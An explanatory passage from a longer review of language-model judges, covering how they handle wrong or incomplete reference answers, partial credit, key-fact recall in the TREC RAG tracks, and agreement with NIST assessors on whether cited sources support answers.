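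Even strong models often fail to give the expected answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put test questions to the models they planned to use as judges. GPT-5's answers disagreed with the reference answers on 10% of 1,000 science questions and 35% of 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Some reference answers may have been incomplete, so these figures may overstate GPT-5's error rate, but a judge without the reference answers could not tell which disagreements were its own errors.

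A judge model that lacks the relevant knowledge tends to grade too leniently rather than make random errors. It is likely to accept a common misconception if it has learned the same one, and it can find little to mark wrong in a fluent explanation of an unfamiliar topic. Lin's exam judges, for example, graded more leniently without the official answers.

### When the judge distrusts the reference

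A judge model may not use the reference answer it is given. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found one error, in which the model had ignored the reference and passed an answer based on its own knowledge.

Lee and colleagues deliberately created this conflict by replacing correct references with wrong ones. They wrote two full-sentence answers to each question, one matching the true reference and the other the false one. For example, when the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A judge that follows its instructions should then accept the answer naming Bing Russell and reject the one naming Shere Khan. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the given reference, whether or not it is true.

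The researchers used both random swaps like this one and plausible ones, such as saying that Iceland consists of glaciers instead of volcanoes. They tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. The table shows accuracy on the science questions before and after the swap.

| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
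| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

After the random swaps, GPT-4o came close to rejecting every answer, which would have given it a score of 50%. It accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the false reference and rejected most of the true answers.

Further tests suggest that the judges' own beliefs caused the errors. When the researchers chose a false reference that matched what a judge already believed, the judge's accuracy hardly fell. Accuracy also fell less for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs.

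Changing the prompt did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the drop on randomly swapped science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, because it could then generate arguments that the reference was wrong.

Lee and colleagues call the failure a "fundamental limitation" of language-model judges, noting that larger models were not consistently better. That is difficult to reconcile with GPT-5's results in their own tests, where its accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points in any of the eight combinations of question set and swap type. They tried the alternative prompts only on GPT-4o, so the failure of those prompts is weak evidence about stronger judges. The Qwen results suggest that training a model to reason may matter more than size, although a smaller reasoning version of Qwen3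 still fell to 58.3% on the random science swaps. The evidence supports the claim that many judges of 2024 and 2025 had a serious weakness, but it does not show that the weakness is permanent.

GPT-5's remaining errors were also different. When the science reference was deliberately false, GPT-5 accepted 98.8% of the answers that matched it, but it sometimes accepted the true answer too. In ordinary grading, where a false reference would be a mistake, accepting the true answer would be correct.

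GPT-5 was the newest judge in the experiment, so the results do not show how the models of late 2026 would do. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) provides indirect evidence from newer judges, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It examines 26 answers that were factually correct but that reference-based labels marked wrong. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers an average of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. The judges that saw only the references seem to have followed them most of the time, even when the references were wrong. If that is typical, the quality of the reference matters more as judges follow references more closely.

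### When the reference leaves out a correct answer

Reference answers are often incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues took 998 answers to general-knowledge questions from an existing collection, which labelled each answer correct or incorrect according to whether it agreed with the reference. People then looked up the facts for 400 of the answers. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were correct, but only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. A mismatch with the reference is therefore much weaker evidence of a wrong answer than a match is of a right one.

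Their grading method, FactForm, uses this asymmetry:

1. A model searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer cannot influence which evidence it finds, and writes a short note of the relevant facts.
2. If the answer matches the reference, it normally gets full marks.
3. If it does not match, the judge checks it against the note.
4. If the answer differs from the reference and the note does not settle the matter, the judge uses its own knowledge. An answer that it believes correct then gets 0.75 instead of 1.

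A program also cuts the score sharply if the answer contains a false statement about what the question asks for. All the language-model judges in the comparison used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Grader | Average score lost on correct answers | Average score given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge with references only | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| FactForm | 0.08 | 0.07 |

FactForm passed many correct answers that would otherwise have failed, but it also gave more credit to wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. If 70% of answers are correct, FactForm is better unless crediting a wrong answer is at least about six times as bad as failing a correct one. Crediting a wrong answer is clearly not that much worse in a general-knowledge benchmark, but it may be in medical advice.

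Even a well-written reference can be too narrow for grading long answers, as some official replies were in Chae and colleagues' fire-safety study. *LEXam*'s prompt could also lead the judge to penalize correct details missing from the reference, because it requires the judge to assume that the reference contains everything a perfect answer needs.

### Incomplete or incorrect?

Human graders often disagree about when an omission becomes an error, and agreement statistics depend on how researchers treat these cases. In *Climate Finance Bench*, Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025) asked a system 330 questions about companies' sustainability reports, such as whether a company had found ways to cut its emissions. A human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each graded the system's answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect.

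| | Judge: correct | Judge: incomplete | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: correct | 120 | 36 | 18 |
| Human: incomplete | 14 | 24 | 25 |
| Human: incorrect | 4 | 6 | 83 |

In Mankour and colleagues' study, the judge chose the same grade as the annotator for 68.7% of answers. Agreement rose to 83.9% when they counted incomplete answers as correct. Their table also gives the agreement when incomplete answers are counted as incorrect, and the kappa for each method.

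| Treatment of incomplete answers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A separate grade | 68.7% | 0.51 |
| Counted as incorrect | 78.2% | 0.57 |
| Counted as correct | 83.9% | 0.64 |

Having fewer grades explains part of the increase, but kappa rises too. The middle grade was the main difficulty. The judge gave the same grade to only 24 of the 63 answers that the annotator considered incomplete, and it graded more of the other 39 as incorrect than as correct. It was also stricter overall, grading 41.8% of answers as correct, compared with the annotator's 52.7%.

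Merging grades can hide differences between judges. When incomplete answers counted as correct, the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched the annotator on 280 answers, and Claude did so on 277. With three separate grades, Llama matched the annotator on 179 answers and Claude on 227. Only one person graded each answer, so the study does not show how well two people would have agreed about the middle grade.

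A judge that splits the answer into claims may miss omissions because it checks only what the answer includes. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared this method with splitting the reference into claims and looking for each one in the answer. One test used 200 answers to ambiguous questions, each containing half of the reference's short answers and no errors. The table shows how often each judge correctly called these answers partial.

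| Judge | Splitting the answer | No splitting | Splitting the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

Splitting the answer did better on a different task, recognising common misconceptions. For all four judges that Zhang tested, it was at least as accurate on this task as grading without splitting. In the norovirus example, splitting the answer would expose the 24-hour error, and splitting the reference would expose the missing advice about food. Splitting both in a single call worked less well than expected, recognising 52% to 80% of the partial answers, fewer than splitting the reference alone. Two separate calls might avoid this, but Zhang did not test them.

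These results are based on counting an answer as incomplete if it omits anything in the reference. Zhang also graded 60 of the answers by a looser standard. Splitting the answer produced grades that matched Zhang's slightly better than not splitting. Splitting the reference is therefore the better choice only when every item in the reference is necessary.

Experts can disagree about what an answer must include, even when they work from the same law. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Three examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 considered the omission nearly fatal, while the one who gave 7 thought the section was implicit in the reasoning. Three language-model judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6, closer to the examiners'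 average of 5.3 than to any one examiner's score.

### Noticing an error and giving credit anyway

A language-model judge can find a mistake and still award the wrong score. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four judges graded 224 high-school students' solutions to 14 mathematics problems, given a reference solution with points for each step. On a sample of 50 solutions, two human graders gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more.

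| Judge | Same score as the expert | Off by two points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

In one solution, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, when it equals sin 2x. Gemini marked this as a major error but gave credit for the later steps, which were mostly reasonable for the wrong function. It gave 11 out of 14 points, while the expert gave 2. In another case, a student checked only the first few terms of a sequence and then made a mistake in a sum. Gemini noted both problems and gave 10 points, while the expert gave 5.

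Mao and colleagues examined 64 solutions on which Gemini and the expert differed by at least two points. In 26 of them, the main disagreement was over how severely to penalise a mistake, often because Gemini gave more credit for work that followed from it. In another 20 it was over gaps in logic, and in the remaining 18 it was over missing steps or unusual presentation.

It is sometimes reasonable to give credit for later steps that build on an error. Under the prompt in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge must not penalize the same error twice. If an early mistake affects a later argument, the judge must assess that argument as if the earlier result were right. Gemini graded the trigonometry solution similarly, but the mathematics experts followed a stricter rule. In the norovirus case, adding 24 hours to Monday evening and concluding that a nurse can work on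 Tuesday night is unsafe advice, even though the sum is correct. A rubric therefore needs to specify whether later steps can earn credit after an earlier error.

A rule against giving credit for work that follows a fatal error might not be enough. Mao and colleagues tried adding a verification step, having the judge continue the student's reasoning before scoring, and combining several judges' votes. All three increased the share of Gemini's scores that were off by at least two points. Even when given two graded examples of the same problem, Gemini and Qwen matched the expert less than 40% of the time. None of these changes, as the researchers describe them, directly imposed such a rule, so it remains untested.

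The judges did better on solutions that language models had written to the same problems, which are more relevant to grading chatbots than the students' solutions. Gemini matched the experts on 67.6% of them but made a substantial error, of two points or more, on 12.8%, even with a reference solution and points for every step.

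## Grading recall of the facts an answer should contain

The judges of the mathematics solutions had a marking scheme that listed what each solution needed. For open questions, someone has to write that list first. Measuring key-fact recall therefore means choosing the facts and then finding them in the answer. NIST's assessors did both by hand in 2003. AutoNuggetizer, which Pradeep and colleagues built for TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, can use a language model for either step or both.

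### From documents to a list of facts

The fully automatic version has four steps:

1. A model-based grader called UMBRELA rates passages from the document collection for relevance to the question. AutoNuggetizer keeps every passage that is at least related to it.
2. GPT-4o reads these passages ten at a time and updates a list of facts, which starts out empty. Each fact has at most 12 words, and the list has at most 30 facts, with the most important first.
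3. GPT-4o labels each fact "vital" or "okay", which is TREC's word for a useful fact. The program then keeps the 20 most important facts. The cut usually removes only useful facts, but it can remove vital ones if there are more than 20.
4. GPT-4o reads an answer alongside up to ten facts at a time and decides whether each fact is fully, partly or not present.

In the last step, the judge sees the question, the answer and the facts, but not the passages that the facts came from.

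### The scoring formulas

The main score in TREC 2024 was strict vital recall, which ignores useful facts and gives no credit for partial matches:

> strict vital recall = (vital facts fully present) / (all vital facts)

Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, also define a weighted score. A fact earns a credit of 1 if it is fully present, 0.5 if it is partly present and 0 if it is absent, and useful facts count half as much as vital ones:

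> weighted score = (credit for vital facts + 0.5 × credit for useful facts) / (number of vital facts + 0.5 × number of useful facts)

The norovirus answer gets these credits:

| Key fact | Label | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away until 48 hours after symptoms stop | Vital | 0 |
| Wash hands with soap and water, because alcohol gel does not kill the virus | Vital | 1 |
| Do not prepare food for others | Useful | 0 |

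Its strict vital recall is 1/2, or 0.5. Its weighted score is (1 + 0.5 × 0) / (2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/2.5, or 0.4. If the answer had recommended soap without mentioning alcohol gel, a judge would probably call the second fact partly present. Strict vital recall would then fall to 0 and the weighted score to 0.2.

On a single question with two vital facts, strict vital recall can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A system's overall score is its average over all questions, which smooths out these jumps. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), which used AutoNuggetizer to compare pairs of chatbot answers, found strict vital recall too harsh when a question had few facts, so it also counted useful facts and partial matches.

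### The 2024 comparison with NIST's assessors

Participants in TREC 2024 answered 301 questions from Bing's search logs in up to 400 words each. One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. NIST's assessors graded 45 systems on 56 of the questions, and their methods for listing the facts an answer should contain differed.

| Questions | Who listed the facts | Who matched them to answers | Assessor's time per list |
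|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | GPT-4o drafted 30 facts and an assessor edited them | The same assessor | About 1 hour |
| 20 | An assessor, without a draft | The same assessor | About 2.5 hours |

In both cases the facts came from documents that assessors had judged relevant, and the assessors saw no model output while matching. Pradeep and colleagues then graded the same answers fully automatically. They also had GPT-4o match the answers to the assessors' lists of facts, to separate errors in matching from differences between lists.

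At the system level, the fully automatic scores agreed well with the human ones. For strict vital recall, Kendall's tau was 0.887 on the questions with edited lists and 0.727 on those with lists written from scratch. Part of the gap arises because fewer questions had lists written from scratch. On a sample of 20 questions with edited lists, tau was 0.826. The rest may arise because assessors who start from a model's draft produce lists closer to the model's own. If so, 0.887 is somewhat too high as a measure of how well the automatic method reproduces independent human judgment.

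Agreement on single questions was much weaker. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the systems separately on each question with an edited list, tau averaged 0.490. Ignoring ties, this means that both methods put about 75% of pairs of systems in the same order, compared with about 94% for a tau of 0.887 and 50% by chance. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores are not good enough for diagnosing individual answers.

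When GPT-4o matched answers to the edited lists instead of writing its own lists, average tau on single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662, which means that about 83% of pairs were in the same order. System-level agreement remained strong. Automating only the matching saves most of the labour when there are many systems. An assessor writes one list per question, but matching the answers from 45 systems to a list of about 14 facts takes some 630 decisions per question.

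*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour. An expert selects passages and writes short notes about what matters in them before any AI is involved. One expert, for example, marked a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and noted that the popularity of avocados had increased crime. The model then only looks for the chosen facts and records the evidence for each match.

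The high system-level figures need another qualification, because weak systems are easy to tell apart from strong ones. In an early analysis of 21 of the 2024 questions, human scores for strict vital recall ranged from 0.67 for the best system to below 0.15 for the worst. Almost any sensible method would rank those two correctly. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another comparison of automatic and manual assessment, in which tau fell from 0.89 across 75 systems to 0.51 among the top 20. Automatic grades are therefore likely to be less reliable for choosing between two leading systems than for ranking the whole field.

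### How strict the model was

Pradeep and colleagues found that GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors when matching facts to answers. The table compares GPT-4o's verdicts with the assessors' on the same answers and edited lists.

| Verdict | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fully present | 35.6% | 27.2% |
| Partly present | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Not present | 57.9% | 54.1% |

GPT-4o differed from the assessors mainly in using the middle grade, "partly present", almost three times as often. It gave fewer full matches and called fewer facts absent. Strict scoring makes GPT-4o look harsher because it counts every "partly present" as zero. If a partial match counts as half instead, most of the difference disappears, with an average credit per fact of 0.39 from the assessors and 0.37 from GPT-4o.

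Assessors agreed with nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's verdicts that a fact was fully present, but GPT-4o gave that verdict to only about two thirds of the facts that assessors considered fully present. If each verdict is counted as either fully present or not, kappa between GPT-4o and the assessors is about 0.65. Only one assessor graded each question, so the study cannot show whether two assessors would have agreed with each other more closely. Pradeep and colleagues warn that results could differ with another model or prompt.

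However, the model was more lenient than the assessor in at least one case. In the example published by Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, both the automatic list and the edited one include the fact that African rulers took captives to slave forts on the coast. One system's answer said that rulers had captives transported to the coast but didn't mention forts. GPT-4o counted the fact as fully present, while the assessor counted it as absent.

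The same answer contained four of the nine vital facts on the automatic list, for a strict vital recall of 0.44, but only one of the six on the edited list, for a recall of 0.17. The gap comes from both the choice of facts and the matching. Two methods can score a single answer this differently even when they rank systems similarly.

### Longer questions in 2025

For TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues replaced short search queries with requests of two or three sentences. One was about how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of different sports. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, each generated facts that an answer should contain. GPT-4.1 merged these into one list and matched it to the answers.

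A second score measured how many parts of the question each answer covered. GPT models drafted a list of parts, such as "athlete compensation issues", and people reviewed it. A part counted as covered if the answer fully contained at least one fact about it, so an answer could cover every part while omitting most of the vital facts.

Assessors edited the automatic lists for 22 questions and matched them to answers by hand. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with those from three versions that used more automation. For strict vital recall, agreement was lowest when models did everything, including judging which documents were relevant. It was higher when assessors judged the documents, and highest when only the matching was automatic.

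Coverage of the question's parts followed a different pattern. Automating only the matching gave lower system-level agreement than automating both listing and matching from documents that assessors had judged relevant. The published scores for the 20 systems that assessors graded by hand give these values of tau:

| Automated steps | Strict vital recall | Parts of the question covered |
|---|---|---|
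| Listing and matching, with documents judged by assessors | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Matching only | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The drop from 0.82 to 0.79 corresponds to 17 pairs of systems in the wrong order instead of 15, out of 190, so it is weak evidence that human-edited lists are worse for this measure. But automatic matching can change the order of systems. Kun-Third, which came first on both measures with human matching, came second on strict vital recall and fourth on coverage with GPT-4.1's matching. Another system rose from sixth to second on coverage. One reason may be that a single verdict can decide whether a whole part of the question counts as covered, so a wrong match can have a large effect.

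In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the assessors. With the same edited lists, it gave all 20 systems a higher strict vital recall than the assessors did, averaging 0.34 compared with their 0.25. The year before, GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors, giving fewer full matches. A correction for strictness that worked in 2024 would have made the 2025 scores less accurate, so researchers need a new comparison with people whenever they change the model or the kind of question.

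Results from another TREC 2025 track, RAGTIME, suggest that matching can cause more disagreement than listing. The task was to write reports from news articles in several languages. Li and colleagues compared automatic rankings with fully manual ones. Tau was 0.578 when people wrote the lists and a model did the matching, and fell only to 0.505 when a model did both.

In RAGTIME, a fact counts as covered only if the cited source also supports the sentence that states it (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026). The main TREC track grades citation support separately, so matching may have been harder in RAGTIME.

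The automated matching also varied between versions. Li and colleagues repeated an experiment that used human-written lists and data from an earlier multilingual track. The original tau was 0.73, and theirs was 0.63. They discussed the difference with the original researchers and attributed it to randomness in the model's output and to stricter versions of the grading software.

### When the list is wrong

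The choice of list can change scores far more than these rank correlations suggest. In TREC 2026, the organisers graded the same answers to 25 questions with lists made by people and with lists made by AutoNuggetizer, using GPT-6.1 Sol to do the matching both times. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median strict vital recall across all systems was 0.488 with the human lists and 0.155 with the automatic ones.

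Switching from human to automatic lists lowered recall much more for some systems than for others. One of Zendel and colleagues' best systems fell from 0.691 to 0.644, while a cheaper one fell from 0.550 to 0.288. The system in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) fell from 0.461 to 0.077. A recall of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the list was human or automatic.

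A list of facts can be incomplete or disputed because of the documents it is drawn from. AutoNuggetizer takes facts only from the documents it receives, so if none of them mentions that alcohol gel fails against norovirus, an answer gets no credit for including this warning. The documents can also contain a fact that another authority would reject, such as Alexandria's 24-hour wait.

Xu, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *RAVine* that facts can also be lost later, when a model that keeps updating a fixed-size list overwrites important facts from earlier passages. Many questions also have more relevant facts than the list can hold. Their alternative extracts facts from each web page separately, groups similar ones and merges each group, so the list's length can vary with the question. It also records which pages each fact came from.

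Deciding what counts as one fact is also difficult. For example, the vital fact about washing hands combines two pieces of advice, to use soap and not to rely on gel. The table shows how strict vital recall for the same norovirus answer changes with the list of facts.

| Vital facts on the list | Strict vital recall |
|---|---|
| Waiting time; soap instead of gel | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Waiting time; soap; gel does not work | 2/3 = 0.67 |
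| Waiting time and soap combined in a single fact | 0/1 = 0 |
| Waiting time; soap instead of gel; no preparing food | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Splitting a fact gives its subject more weight, and combining facts can leave an answer with no credit for something it got right. NIST's assessors often changed how the model had divided the facts. For the question about African rulers, GPT-4o listed the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors as one vital fact. The assessor's list has three separate facts instead, all labelled useful.

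Near-duplicates have the same effect as splitting. One automatic list for that question has three vital facts about how essential the rulers were to the scale or success of the trade, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid redundancy. An answer that makes this one point well could match three of the list's 11 vital facts.

Li and colleagues avoid some duplication by writing each key fact as a question with a set of accepted answers. In their example, "305 feet" and "93 meters" both answer a question about the height of the Statue of Liberty, so they count once, whereas they could become two facts if written as statements. The format also specifies whether a graded answer must include every item in the set or only one, which matters for questions such as what causes a disease.

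### Who decides what is vital

The last row of the norovirus table differs from the first only in that the warning about food is labelled vital. The warning is essential for a cook but may be only useful for an office worker, and we can't tell from the question who is asking. People and models also tend to label different shares of facts vital. In TREC 2024, assessors labelled about 60% of their facts vital, while GPT-4o labelled 72.5% of its facts vital across all 301 questions.

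GPT-4o and the assessors can also disagree about individual facts. In the African rulers example, GPT-4o had labelled three of the six facts that the assessor considered vital as useful, including the rulers' alliances with European traders. The assessors received the drafts without labels, so they were not deliberately overruling the model. Under strict vital recall, an answer that mentions the alliances gets credit for them with the assessor's labels but not with GPT-4o's.

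A list can also have no vital facts, as happened with two of the 25 human-written lists in TREC 2026. Every system scored zero on those two questions, so a perfect system could have scored only 0.92 overall.

One remedy is to have several assessors label the facts. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a 2006 method by Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman that combines the assessors' labels into degrees of importance. A fact that four out of five assessors consider vital would count for more than one that only two do, so the score reflects their disagreement instead of depending on one assessor's decision.

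Counting how many documents mention a fact is a cheaper substitute for human labels, but it worked poorly for Li and colleagues. They generated many candidate facts for each RAGTIME topic and selected 20 in three different ways. They then compared the system rankings from these lists with the ranking from human-written lists, using automatic matching for both.

| How they selected the 20 facts | Tau with human-written lists |
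|---|---|
| Most often mentioned | 0.541 |
| At random | 0.591 |
| By a classifier using 19 quality criteria | 0.734 |

Choosing the most common facts worked slightly worse than choosing at random. Common facts may include background that every news report repeats, whereas an essential detail may appear in only one or two articles. The classifier, which learned from human-written facts, used criteria such as clarity, relevance and fit with the reader's request.

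### Length and preference

Longer answers have more room for key facts. Zendel and colleagues found that the average rank correlation between length and recall within a question was 0.72 with the automatic lists in TREC 2026, and 0.42 on another 17 questions with rubrics written by people. Better systems may also write longer answers, so these correlations do not prove that adding words raises the score. But key-fact recall has no penalty for length, so a developer who optimises for it may end up with answers longer than readers want.

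On those 17 questions, assessors also compared two of the systems side by side. They favoured the one with the lower strict vital recall (0.853 versus 0.892) on 13 questions. Its answers were shorter on 15 questions and, by a standard readability formula, easier to read on all 17. Neither length nor readability predicted how strongly assessors preferred it on a given question, so the reason for the preference is unclear.

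### Why wrong statements cost nothing

Key-fact recall does not penalize false statements. The norovirus answer gets no credit for its waiting time because it doesn't give the 48-hour rule. An answer that said nothing about when to return would get the same score, although it would be less likely to send an infectious person back to work.

An answer can get a perfect score even if it contradicts one of the key facts. Suppose an answer includes all three key facts but adds that 24 hours is enough for anyone who feels well. If the judge still marks the 48-hour rule as fully present, strict vital recall and the weighted score are both 1. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues say that their evaluation does not consider hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up.

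A small change to the matching step can catch some of these errors. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) evaluates reports meant to help readers judge whether news is trustworthy. Assessors can mark that a report supports, partly supports, omits or contradicts an expected answer, and contradictions go into a separate score. The norovirus answer would have one contradiction, while an answer that left out the waiting time would have none. But systems are ranked only by the supportive score, so a system can come first despite contradicting some of the expected answers.

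This check also covers only subjects on the list. If an answer claimed that antibiotics cure norovirus, it would not contradict any of the three key facts, and neither score would change. Catching that error requires checking the answer's own claims, as FActScore does.

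## Grading whether cited sources support the answer

A simpler way to check an answer's claims is to compare each one with the source the answer cites for it. The judge then needs no reference answer, list of key facts or web search. But judges and human assessors often disagree about whether a source supports a sentence, and judges usually give more credit than the assessors do.

### Full, partial and no support

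In the TREC evaluations, a grader compares one sentence of an answer with one cited passage. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, define three labels:

- **Full support (1 point):** The passage backs everything in the sentence.
- **Partial support (0.5 points):** The passage backs some of the sentence but not all of it.
- **No support (0 points):** The passage backs none of the sentence. A sentence without a citation gets this label automatically.

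The points give two scores:

> weighted citation precision = points / number of citations graded
>
> weighted citation recall = points / number of sentences in the answer

Suppose the pages cited in the norovirus answer say the following.

| Sentence | Cited page | Points |
|---|---|---|
| You can return 24 hours after symptoms stop | None | 0 |
| Hands need washing with soap and water, because alcohol gel does not kill the virus | Recommends soap and water but does not mention gel | 0.5 |
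| Most people recover within two or three days | Gives the same recovery time | 1 |

Precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. The uncited sentence lowers recall but not precision.

Neither score depends on whether the source is right. For example, citing the City of Alexandria's page for the 24-hour rule would raise both to 2.5/3, or 0.83, if the judge accepted the page as full support. If the answer instead gave the correct 48 hours without a citation, recall would stay at 0.5. Citation recall therefore measures how much of an answer readers can trace to a source, but they still have to judge the source themselves.

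### The TREC 2024 comparison

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of NIST's assessors on answers from 45 submissions to 36 topics, for which the assessors made 10,907 judgments. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, which was too many for people to read, so GPT-4o and the assessors graded only the first. As a result, precision and recall were identical for any answer with a citation in every sentence. Adding irrelevant citations after a good first one also didn't lower a system's score, although precision is supposed to penalise that.

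GPT-4o labeled one sentence-passage pair at a time. Its prompt included a warning that fluent answers can contain slight inaccuracies and an instruction to give a label without an explanation. On 22 topics, the assessors graded 6,742 pairs without seeing GPT-4o's labels. On the other 14 topics, they graded 4,165 pairs after seeing GPT-4o's labels, which they could change.

The two sides chose the same label for 56% of the pairs that assessors graded from scratch. The published figures give this breakdown:

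| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Assessor: partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| Assessor: none | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

Agreement between GPT-4o and the assessors was low, with a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o gave more credit than the assessor on 31% of pairs and less on 13%. Assessors agreed with about three quarters of its "none" verdicts and two thirds of its "full" verdicts, but only a third of its "partial" verdicts. When GPT-4o chose "partial", assessors found no support more often than they found partial support.

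GPT-4o gave pairs an average of 0.64 points, while the assessors gave 0.53. That year it was stricter than the assessors in matching key facts to answers, so a judge can be more lenient than assessors on one criterion and stricter on another.

System-level agreement was much better. Kendall's tau was above 0.79 for both precision and recall, whether or not the assessors had seen GPT-4o's labels. Some of the agreement on recall required no judgment, because both sides automatically gave uncited sentences zero. One system, for example, had a precision of 0.698 but a recall of 0.445, because roughly a third of its sentences had no citation. The high tau for precision is better evidence that GPT-4o and the assessors judge citations similarly, because uncited sentences don't affect precision.

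### Better grading or anchoring?

Exact agreement rose to 72% and kappa to about 0.57 on the topics where assessors saw GPT-4o's label first. The label may have helped assessors notice text they would have missed. It may also have anchored them, keeping their own labels close to GPT-4o's.

Different topics probably do not explain the increase, because GPT-4o gave similar shares of each label in both groups, with 46% "full" on the topics that assessors graded from scratch and 49% on the others.

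| Disagreement between GPT-4o and the assessor | Label hidden | Label shown |
|---|---|---|
| One step apart (full or none against partial) | 36.6% | 20.4% |
| Two steps apart (full against none) | 7.4% | 7.5% |

Large disagreements did not become rarer when assessors saw the labels. Agreement rose only because they disagreed less often between adjacent labels, where either choice is often defensible and a suggestion can easily sway the decision. This fits anchoring better than improved reading. If the labels had helped assessors find text they would otherwise have missed, large disagreements should have become rarer, because overlooking a supporting passage typically turns "full" into "none". The assessors still rejected 28% of the labels, so they were not simply copying them.

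A firmer answer would require an experiment in which some assessors see GPT-4o's label and others grade the same pairs without it. Including some deliberately wrong labels would show how often people accept a bad suggestion. Thakur and colleagues did neither, so 56% is the safer estimate of how often GPT-4o agrees with independent graders. Showing the label first may still be a reasonable way to save time, but the resulting grades are poor evidence that GPT-4o is accurate.

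### A third opinion on 537 disagreements

Thakur and colleagues also examined whether GPT-4o or the assessor was right when the two disagreed. They drew about 15 disagreements at random from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person grade them from scratch.

| Topics | Chose GPT-4o's label | Chose the assessor's label |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor graded from scratch | 51% | 31% |
| Assessor saw GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% |

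In the remaining cases, the new person chose the label that neither side had chosen.

Sampling only disagreements is a fair way to compare GPT-4o with the assessors, because they gave the same label to every other pair. If the new person's labels were right, GPT-4o was more accurate overall than the assessors. But the sample does not show how often either was right, since both could be wrong where they agreed. Even if the new person had accepted every label that GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on, the new person's labels would have matched GPT-4o's on only about 78% of the from-scratch pairs and the assessors' on about 70%.

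The comparison also depends on one person's labels, and that person seems to have been unusually generous. They labeled half of the disputed pairs as fully supported, whereas the assessors had found no support in 47% of them. GPT-4o had given the higher label in about seven out of ten disagreements, so anyone who tended to label generously would have agreed with it more often. The result is a good reason to doubt that the assessors' labels were always correct, but weak evidence that GPT-4o is better than a careful expert.

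Llama 3.1 405B, another language model, graded the same pairs with GPT-4o's prompt and agreed with GPT-4o even more, with a kappa of 0.60 on the from-scratch topics. Its kappa with the assessors was −0.20. The two models may share tendencies in grading, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both graded about half of the disputed pairs "partial".

### Typical mistakes

Thakur and colleagues read through some of the disagreements and found that GPT-4o tended to make these mistakes:

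- It confused related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists".
- It did not check the whole sentence, especially the end, and so gave full support too readily.
- It gave partial support to a passage on the same theme that did not back any part of the sentence.

The human assessors made different ones:

- They overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage and marked "none" instead of "full".
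- They sometimes marked "full" when the passage contained no support, possibly because they relied on what they already knew about the topic.

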